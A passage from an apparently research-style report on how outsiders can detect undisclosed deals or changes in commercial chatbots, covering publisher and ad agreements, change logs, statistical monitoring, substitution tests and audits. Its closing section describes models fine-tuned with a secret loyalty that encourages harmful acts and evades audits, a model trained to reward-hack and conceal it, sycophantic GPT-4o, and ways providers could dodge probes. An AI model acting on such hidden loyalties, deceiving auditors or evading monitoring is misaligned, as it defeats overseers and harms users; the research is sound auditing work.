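Chan treats attestation as something a company could announce plans to adopt, and expects it to slow a chatbot down somewhat. If a company did adopt it, somebody would still have to check the reports. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* that attestation has no effect on security if a system only logs the results and nobody looks at them. For a chatbot, the user's app could refuse to connect when the hashes don't match. But the chatbot's developer usually writes the app too, so independent researchers would need their own way to run the check.

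### Why publishing is still worthwhile

The best argument for publishing the system prompt is that it makes the easiest way to change a chatbot's behavior riskier. After the May scandal, two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the system prompt was the way to change a chatbot's output very quickly. A developer can still move an instruction elsewhere, and the published prompt might then reassure people who ought to be suspicious. But fine-tuning takes more preparation, and doctoring a search index may involve another team. The more people who work on a change, the more of them can object to it or report it.

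Leaked prompts are a poor substitute for published ones. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, would not show its prompt, xAI seemed to have abandoned its openness. Willison later thought a display fault might have been the cause. Another user got Heavy to produce a prompt, but it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. If xAI had published the prompt, they could at least have held the company to it.

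A published prompt also leaves a dated record, and people outside the company can keep their own copies. Willison's software checks Anthropic's prompts every day and highlights any changes. It shows, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 had one prompt from October 2025 and another from 18 January 2026. If an official's diary later revealed a meeting with Anthropic in January 2026, a journalist could see which lines had changed around that date and ask both sides about them, though the timing would not prove that the official had asked for the changes.

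The public record of Grok's prompts can be useful even when it is wrong. Outsiders could show that xAI had used an unpublished prompt in July because they could compare xAI's explanation with the history of published prompts. They were lucky that xAI quoted the missing line. Willison recommended that xAI update the GitHub repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, which would have made the line public as soon as Grok began using it, without special hardware.

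## OpenAI's agreements with publishers and advertisers

OpenAI pays some publishers for their journalism, and since February 2026 companies have paid OpenAI to advertise in ChatGPT. Both kinds of agreement give an outside party a commercial interest in what ChatGPT shows users. The public knows these agreements exist but has not seen all their terms.

In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a leaked pitch deck for OpenAI's "Preferred Publisher Program". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"*, OpenAI offered its chosen publishers payments based on the number of views and more prominent display of their content in ChatGPT, including links that respond when a user hovers over them and quotations inside the answer. In return, OpenAI would get the publishers' current articles, and their archives for training. Members included the Associated Press,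 the Financial Times, Le Monde and the German publisher Axel Springer.

OpenAI confirmed that it had partnerships with many publishers, but said the leaked version was out of date and contained "a number of mischaracterizations". OpenAI does not identify them in the reply as The Decoder reports it. It may have dropped the offer of prominence, reworded it or never made it in that form.

### Which terms took effect

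OpenAI announced some terms itself. Its *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* says the deal would add "recent and authoritative content" to ChatGPT. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, the Guardian's agreement pays it for short summaries and extracts, with proper credit.

ChatGPT was bad at giving that credit at first. In 2024 Columbia University's Tow Center took 200 quotations from the articles of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT where each came from. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* reports that 153 of the answers were wrong or partly wrong. The French site Next repeated an experiment on false links, testing links to two OpenAI partners, Le Monde and Politico Europe. Its article *ChatGPT produit de faux liens vers les médias partenaires d'OpenAI*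 describes how a reader looking for coverage of a French political scandal could land on a column about the "summer body".

According to *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), a study by the search consultancy RESONEO, OpenAI now receives current articles from its partners, who can send them directly. ChatGPT can therefore use an article before any crawler (a program that collects web pages) has visited it.

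OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed that it pays publishers based on views. If it does pay this way, each extra appearance of a partner's article costs it money, which gives it a reason to show partners less often unless their contracts require it to feature them prominently.

The evidence on prominence is also limited. A forum thread, *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, quotes a news report that the publisher's content would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's search results. The claim is consistent with the deck, but the report relied on one unnamed source. Researchers have to count ChatGPT's citations to find out whether it favours OpenAI's partners.

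### How an agreement could work through search

When ChatGPT searches the web, the model usually receives only a title and a short text for each result. RESONEO captured 1,249 answers in July 2026 and found that a typical answer in the free version drew on 11 pages from eight sites. The model almost never opened a page, so whoever controls the list of results has a great deal of influence over the answer.

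Suppose the search system scores each article for relevance and adds a bonus of 0.05 for licensed publishers. An unlicensed article scores 0.82 and a licensed one 0.80. With the bonus, the licensed article scores 0.85 and ranks first. If only one of them fits on the list of results sent to the model, the model never receives the unlicensed article, although the model's weights and system prompt are unchanged. A tester could easily miss the bonus, because it changes the order only when two articles have similar scores. A question about a scoop that only one newspaper has would not reveal it.

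OpenAI could also favour a partner after the model has written its answer. ChatGPT sometimes attaches several sources to one statement but displays the name of only the first. A rule that put partners first could change which source is named without changing the text of the answer.

RESONEO found possible evidence of real contracts in the search results. The API showed a limit on how many words ChatGPT may use from each source. The usual limit was 200 words. For 11 sites, including Le Monde, Politico and Bild, it was 100, and all 11 belonged to known licensees. RESONEO infers that the 100-word limit is a contract clause. This is reasonable but not certain, because a third group of sites had a 25-word limit and included publishers both with and without agreements.

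If RESONEO is right, the clause restricts what ChatGPT may do with a partner's work and doesn't promote it. A copy of ChatGPT's system prompt that RESONEO published in March included an instruction to obey the word limits and gave the default as 200 words. ChatGPT received the limits for particular publishers with its search results. A reader of the prompt would therefore have learned that limits existed, but not which publishers had negotiated a different one.

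### Do licensed publishers get more citations?

The best-known British evidence comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank that put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, the Sun in 1% and the BBC in none.

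With 100 questions, the margin of error on the 58% is about ten percentage points either way, so the Guardian's lead is not due to chance. But Google's Gemini also cited the Guardian more than any other outlet, in 53% of its answers. These tools may cite the Guardian often for other reasons, perhaps because it has no hard paywall, and the OpenAI deal may have little effect.

Two German studies provide stronger evidence. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT favours publishers that have licensing agreements with OpenAI. They collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks and compared ChatGPT's website with the API. The Decoder reports that Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de supplied about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. Welt.de was the top source on the website but ranked 61st in the API.

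Public broadcasters also made up a larger share of sources on the website than through the API, at 34.6% against 12.2%. Their share was nearly three times as high on the website, while Axel Springer's was more than six times as high. The website therefore cites established media more in general, and the licence may explain the rest of Axel Springer's increase.

But apps and APIs ordinarily differ in how they search, too. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, ChatGPT cited 641 English-language sites, while one of OpenAI's API models cited 21 and ran a search for only half of the requests.

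The think tank Agora avoided this problem by comparing five AI products from four companies. It gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 675 prompts in total and analysed 4,811 citations. *The new gatekeepers*, a summary by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs, reports that ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Each of the other four products cited a German public broadcaster most. Agora suggests the Axel Springer partnership may be one factor.

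Together, the German results make it fairly likely that the partnership affects what ChatGPT cites in German. They do not show that OpenAI gives partners a bonus when ChatGPT selects sources. Welt.de could also be cited often because OpenAI receives its articles sooner, or because the licence covers text that other publishers keep behind a paywall.

RESONEO found no general advantage for publishers with OpenAI agreements in how ChatGPT handles their text. When results came from the same search engine, hundreds of publishers without agreements got summaries of the same format, length and freshness. But RESONEO compared articles that had already reached the model, so it would have missed a ranking bonus, which would take effect earlier.

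The dominance of a few outlets in AI answers is weaker evidence still, because a few popular newspapers could dominate without any contracts. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, applied a standard index of market concentration to IPPR's data. The four AI tools were far more concentrated than any route to online news in Britain in 2017, although the two datasets are not directly comparable. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined over 366,000 citations and found that the products of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google all relied heavily on a small number of news outlets, though each favoured different ones.

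### Publishers that block the crawlers

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that many publishers without a deal have told AI companies not to crawl their sites. They do this in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. The BBC is one of these publishers, which probably explains why ChatGPT never cited it in IPPR's test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 for 0.2%, and suggests that Grok may take a more permissive approach to crawling.

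Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, found that 2,613 of 8,082 news and media sites had blocked ChatGPT's crawlers by December 2025. Large and reliable outlets were especially likely to block them, and these are the outlets a researcher would naturally compare with OpenAI's partners. They also found that sites that blocked Perplexity's crawler lost 46–48% of the visitors Perplexity had been sending them.

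A block of that strength can make ChatGPT appear to favour licensees when it doesn't. Suppose it has no such preference, and every site that allows its crawler gets 100 citations a month. Half of the unlicensed publishers block the crawler and lose 47 citations each. The average for unlicensed publishers falls to 76.5, so licensees appear to get 31% more. If the blocks removed every citation, as they seem to have done for the BBC, licensees would appear to get twice as many.

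The true distortion could be larger, because Zhou and colleagues found that the visitors lost by large publishers went mostly to other large publishers that were still accessible, many of which are OpenAI partners. OpenAI also chose its partners partly for their quality, so ChatGPT might have cited them often even without a deal. Varun Shetty, who handles OpenAI's media partnerships, told a publishers' conference that it had wanted "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each priority market, according to Press Gazette.

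A better study would start tracking citations before a publisher signs a deal. Suppose a newspaper already allows OpenAI's crawler, and its share of ChatGPT's news citations rises from 4% before the deal to 9% after it. Over the same months, similar newspapers that allow the crawler but have no deal rise from 4% to 6%. The deal's estimated effect is then the extra three percentage points. Researchers could also compare how often ChatGPT cites licensed and unlicensed sites that publish the same news agency report word for word. If it consistently cited the licensed copy, differences in journalistic quality could not be the reason.

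### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below an answer with a "sponsored" label. OpenAI matches them to the subject of the conversation, so a user who asks for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. It does not place them near conversations about health or politics.

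OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adds that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT cannot see them unless the user shares one with it. If this is true, an advertiser is buying space next to the answer, and the purchase is not a deal in the sense used here because it doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

A second leak to Adweek showed that StackAdapt, which sells advertising space, was offering ads in ChatGPT for $15 to $60 per thousand views, with a minimum commitment of $50,000. The price rose when several advertisers matched the same prompt, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ad strategy comes into focus in leaked StackAdapt pitch deck*. These terms show that OpenAI could earn more from conversations about products that several companies want to sell, though they don't contradict OpenAI's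 promise.

### Testing the promise about ads

Users of the Free plan can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and tools, so researchers could compare answers from accounts with and without ads. They could recruit volunteers on that plan, randomly assign half of them to the ad-free setting, and have everyone ask the same questions about meal kits during the same hours. Reviewers who don't know which group an answer came from would record whether it names the advertiser, how high it ranks the advertiser's product and how favourably it describes the product.

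Random assignment matters because people who ask what to buy get both more ads and more product names. Without it, the researchers would probably find more brand names in conversations with ads than in those without, even if the ads did not change the model's answers.

Comparing free accounts with paid ones would mislead the volunteers. RESONEO found that free accounts never used ChatGPT's slower "thinking" mode, which typically drew on about 100 pages, compared with 11 in the faster mode. The volunteers should also avoid Temporary Chats, which never show ads.

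The formula used earlier for comparing two countries also gives the number of answers needed here. If ChatGPT mentions the advertiser in 20% of answers without ads and 25% with them, the researchers need about 1,090 answers per group. For a rise from 20% to 30%, they need about 290 per group.

This experiment tests only whether showing someone an ad changes that person's answer. OpenAI could also favour advertisers in everyone's answers, including those of people who have turned ads off, and the two groups' answers would then look the same. To test for this, the researchers would need an advertiser to buy ads in ChatGPT only in randomly chosen months, while keeping the rest of its marketing constant. The periods would have to be long, because RESONEO found that ChatGPT reuses the same product descriptions for weeks or months.

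### What the leak and the tests each revealed

The leaked deck showed that OpenAI had considered offering publishers prominence in exchange for content, and paying them by the view. Researchers could not have learned either from ChatGPT's answers, however many they collected. They could also use the deck to decide what to test. Without some knowledge of the publisher deals, a researcher who noticed the many links to welt.de would have had little reason to suspect a contract.

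But the deck was a sales document, and OpenAI disowned at least part of it. Only tests could show what ChatGPT did afterwards, including that it failed to credit partners correctly in 2024 and later favoured welt.de. RESONEO may have found a contract term from outside, but it needed technical data that OpenAI can withdraw. On 21 July 2026, while RESONEO was collecting answers, OpenAI removed from this data the name of the search engine behind each result.

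OpenAI could settle the question of a ranking bonus by stating whether its search system takes licences into account. IPPR wants AI companies to go further and put a standard label on news answers explaining how the companies chose the sources. ChatGPT currently labels ads as sponsored, but a citation that ranked higher because of a contract would look like any other citation.

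## Monitoring commercial models for unannounced changes

Comparing a chatbot across countries would miss a deal that changed it everywhere at once. To find such a change, outsiders have to compare the model with its earlier versions. They can read the developer's change log, or send the model the same request at regular intervals and check whether its answers change.

### What developers record

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* go back to July 2024 and cover new models, retired models, revisions of the Model Spec and updates to existing models. Some entries are precise. In January 2026 OpenAI recorded an update to the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, and in March it wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe". Other entries contain almost no information. In August 2024 OpenAI announced "Bug fixes and performance improvements" to GPT-4o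 and admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed.

The notes also have gaps. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model deployed less than a week earlier, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking in ChatGPT, and by mistake it also reduced the time for the setting meant for users who want longer reasoning. Both reductions appear in an entry dated 4 February, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake. The notes are about models, so they leave out changes to other parts of ChatGPT, such as the removal of the block on David Mayer's name. A separate log, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, covers product features such as switching between accounts on a phone.

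As of August 2026, no entry in OpenAI's model notes listed a request from a government, litigant or business partner as the reason for a change. OpenAI may have had no such requests to record, but the notes also have no regular place for them.

An update in April 2025 showed how little users can learn from a vague release note. OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and described part of the update as "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a likely cause. Among other changes, the company had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The new version had done well in OpenAI's own tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought it felt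 slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company completed the rollout on a Friday, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It also acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to tell users about future updates, subtle or not, and to list their known limitations. The entry on thinking time is dated more than three weeks after the first cut, which suggests that OpenAI has not always told users promptly, though it may have posted an earlier version.

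A developer can also fail to notice that its own model has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

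Users complained from early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, about a month after the fault began. Anthropic did not know about the fault in the first weeks, so even an honestly kept change log could not have described it then.

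### Tracking log probabilities

Frequent testing with ordinary questions is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper presents a far cheaper test, which sends a one-letter prompt and requests a single token in reply.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one partly at random. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the answer does. For example, a model might give the same word before and after an update even though the word's probability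 fell from 62% to 58%.

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to speak gently of a president. Even an unrelated prompt such as "x" can reveal the update, because fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights slightly, which affects its responses to prompts on other topics.

The log probabilities also fluctuate when the model stays the same, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different chips. The test has to distinguish a real shift from this noise:

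1. The tester sends "x" N times and records the log probabilities for the first token of each reply. Later, the tester does the same again.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token i, the tester calculates the average log probability in the first set of replies, aᵢ, and in the second set, bᵢ.
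4. The test statistic S is the average size of the difference across all n tokens: S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n
5. A permutation test estimates how often noise alone would produce a difference this large. The tester mixes the 2N replies together, splits them at random into two groups of N and calculates S again, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as it was originally.

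Suppose the replies list three tokens, and their averages move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.53, −1.10 and −3.20. The differences are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20, so S is 0.11. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester can conclude that the model or the system running it has changed.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 examples, and removed weights or added random noise in others. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

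Log-probability tracking scored 0.915. A test that used 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compared the text of answers to 25 prompts scored 0.670. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its price. At GPT-4.1's rates, checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text comparison.

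The new test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was much worse at detecting LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less. A developer that used a light LoRA update to carry out a deal would therefore be more likely to escape notice.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, every hour for more than four months. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict rule, flagging a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens have typically become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the rule could miss the kind of subtle changes the laboratory test caught.

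The researchers found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at 7 of the 10 providers. They did not count how many the providers had announced, and no provider confirmed any. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, but that doesn't rule out deals. API customers can often choose a dated version that should stay fixed, so a developer could make the change a deal requires in the next version, when customers expect the model to behave differently.

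### Border inputs

Log-probability tracking depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

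Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. The model gives each token a score, called a logit. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

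Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between logits. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always outputs the token with the highest logit. For most prompts, this hides a small update, because the same token has the highest logit before and after it. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. Even at a very low temperature, the model samples randomly among those tokens until an update breaks the tie.

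Suppose two tokens are tied, so each appears in half of the answers, and an update then creates a gap of 0.05 between their logits. The probability of the leading token becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05/T)), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 this is 51.2%, which is very hard to distinguish from 50%, but at 0.01 it is 99.3%. If the tester sends the prompt ten times at the lower temperature, the chance of ten identical answers is about 94%, compared with 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%, without the update.

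The paper also derives a general measure of how easily a tester can detect a small change, the squared signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens it reduces to p(1 − p)g²/T², where T is the temperature, p is the probability of the first token and g is the rate at which the update widens the gap between the two logits. When the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is one quarter at every temperature. Cutting the temperature to a tenth therefore raises the ratio a hundredfold, so the tester needs roughly a hundredth as many requests to detect a very small change. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² as the temperature approaches zero, so the ratio also falls towards zero.

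Exact ties between logits are common in practice, although they should almost never happen given how many values a logit can take. This is probably because computers round the logits and because noise from batches and chips makes near ties behave like exact ones. The researchers found border inputs by sending each of many one-token prompts three times at a temperature of zero and keeping those that produced more than one answer.

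They tried this on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. This rose to 78% when they used 2,000 prompts and paid for extra tokens on models that have to reason before answering. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result may not hold for the most advanced commercial models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token.

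In a laboratory test on altered open models, monitoring with border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

The live monitoring was smaller than the search for border inputs. The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log. On 29 January 2026, the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Two other changes involved a DeepSeek model at the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had replaced the same DeepSeek model that month, so these companies may have made a similar swap.

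### Detecting a substituted model

A provider may also advertise one model and answer some requests with another, usually to save money. It could carry out a deal the same way, by routing certain questions to a more compliant model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text were weak at detecting when a provider had substituted another model. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of answers worked better on larger models, but it also did no better than chance when the provider substituted only 20% of the answers. Asking the model for its name was not much use either, because models seldom report their version correctly and a system prompt can instruct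 them to give another name.

Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but some APIs did not return them, including Anthropic's in March 2025. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues considered the trusted hardware used for attestation the most robust solution. In their trial, it reduced the system's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

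Mei, Tian and colleagues made progress with text alone in *API-TAIL* (October 2026). Their test requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, which the tester runs privately. The tester sends the provider 200 ordinary prompts and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more surprising or all somewhat less. The tester therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. If there are more of these than honest settings would produce, the test raises an alarm.

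The table gives the test's power to detect a substitution from 200 requests. The substitute for Qwen was the previous release, hosted by another company, and the substitute for Gemma was a sibling model. The false-alarm rates come from 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest.

| Advertised model and answers | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted | Highest false-alarm rate |
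|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, longer answers | 19% | 69% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, longer answers | 95% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

Across 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the test's median power to detect 10% substitution was 99%. The test almost completely failed in one case, detecting the previous Qwen release from its developer's own platform at most 7% of the time in longer answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

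That failure matters for deals, because a developer would probably use a lightly fine-tuned copy of its current model, which could resemble the original even more closely than the previous release does. Outsiders also can't run the test on ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those models' weights secret. For an open model, a tester who suspects that a provider reroutes questions about a president should ask 200 questions about the president, because a batch of ordinary prompts might not include any that the provider reroutes.

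The test also flags models when a provider adds a system prompt. It flagged one provider that does this openly in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. An outsider could therefore use the test to notice an undisclosed system prompt, but could not tell it apart from a substituted model.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these alarms shows what caused a change, let alone whether an outside party asked for it. Log-probability tracking responds to new chips and software as well as new weights. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the system labels tokens. Routine maintenance is frequent, so most alarms probably have harmless causes.

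The tester's next step is to ask the model about specific issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues at OpenAI and DeepSeek, and reports that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy. Such a system uses far more requests than a one-letter probe, but it can show which subjects a model has started to refuse. It would make sense to run the one-letter probe every hour and the long list of questions whenever the probe detects a change.

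The probe may also never encounter the change. Anthropic's routing fault, for example, affected only some requests. If hourly probes had the same 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server as other requests, there would have been about an 18% chance of at least one going there in a day. A single odd reply would hardly have moved the daily average. A tester using Claude through Amazon's cloud service would have had even less chance of encountering the fault, because misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The fault was also "sticky", so users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it while others noticed nothing. Similarly, a monitor with an account in one country would not detect a deal that applied only to accounts in another.

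Other changes occur outside the part of the system that the probe tests. A one-token answer to "x" would not trigger an output filter for criticism of a president. It would also be unaffected by a doctored search index, because the model would not need to search. The block on Brian Hood's name affected the ChatGPT app but not the API. The unauthorised prompt change in May 2025 affected the Grok bot on X, so a probe of xAI's API might not have detected it.

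Claude Code had the same problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API, so an API probe would have missed them. In March, the company lowered the tool's default level of reasoning and explained this in a message inside the product. Later that month, a bug made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. In April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told Claude to keep most final responses to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but engineers later ran more evaluations, removing lines one at a time to isolate their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed the change four days after releasing it.

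A provider could also try to evade the probe by detecting one-letter requests and sending them to an unchanged copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can make this harder by varying their prompts, since longer ones work at least as well and cost only a little more.

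### How a complete change log would help

An alarm is weak evidence of a deal today partly because developers do not promise to log every change. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year, one of them for a government, and a monitor detects them all. Without a log, an investigator cannot tell which of the 50 alarms came from the government's change. If the developer logs the other 49, the investigator can concentrate on the one alarm without an entry. Even with two false alarms a year, only three alarms would need investigation.

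To be useful for this purpose, an entry would need to include the exact time of the change, the part of the system involved, and the products, countries and customers affected. It would also need to include the expected effect on the model's behaviour, the reason for the change and whether an outside party had asked for it. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults gives dates, affected models and the share of misrouted requests on each platform, which shows that a developer can provide much of this information.

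Without Together AI's log, one alarm would have remained unexplained. For detecting a deal, though, a mismatch between an alarm and the log would be more informative than a match. Suppose a monitor detects a change on 14 March, and follow-up questions show that only the answers about the president have become vaguer. The developer's log has no entry for that day, or lists only new chips. If the developer has promised a complete log, it has either broken that promise or made a mistake, and a journalist or regulator can ask which. They can also compare the date of the change with the dates of meetings and correspondence.

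Regulators have another reason to want such a log. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a company may no longer be serving the model described in its compliance documents, which would make published evaluations less reliable evidence about the deployed system.

The easiest way to evade even a complete log is to hide one change among many. OpenAI says a ChatGPT update often combines many minor adjustments, which it tests independently before merging them into a single model. A developer could include the softer answers about the president in such a bundle and truthfully log "improvements to tone". The monitor would raise one alarm, which would match one log entry, so nobody would have a reason to look further. To prevent this, the developer would have to list each adjustment separately, or publish results from before and after every update on a fixed set of questions that included heads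 of government. Outside monitors could then ask the same questions and compare their results with the developer's.

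## Auditing models that have been given a secret loyalty

Change logs and regular probes help someone who has followed a model for months. But an auditor may receive a single finished model with no history, in which a deal takes effect only in rare conversations. Nobody knows how many real deals auditors have missed, so to test auditing methods, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and count how often auditors find it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

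Samuel Marks and colleagues established the format in 2025 with a blind auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The teams' access varied, and one useful technique, examining features inside the model, requires the weights. The game did not test whether auditors could find a loyalty, because the hidden objective did not serve any particular person or organisation.

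### A loyalty to one politician

Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger ran that test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to encourage harmful acts when a user with extreme views wanted to help a particular politician.

The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations of that kind. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not an extremist, and at most 1% where the user supported a different politician, so someone who asked ordinary questions about the politician would almost never have seen anything odd.

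The researchers audited the models with five fixed techniques:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the first words of the model's answer, so that it had to continue from them.
- They did the same with the first words of what looked like a private scratchpad.
- They removed the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text.
- They opened a conversation and let the model write both sides of it.

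Users of an ordinary chat app can use only the first of these. For each technique, the researchers sent ten prompts three times each, giving 30 answers per model. They repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge. Another AI model screened the answers, and the researchers checked all 106 that it flagged and judged 71 to be genuine.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result of any technique on any of the three models | All five techniques combined, by model |
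|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what triggers this loyalty | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 5 of 30 (17%) | 3–6% |
| 5 | Both the trigger and the name | 10 of 30 (33%) | 5–17% |

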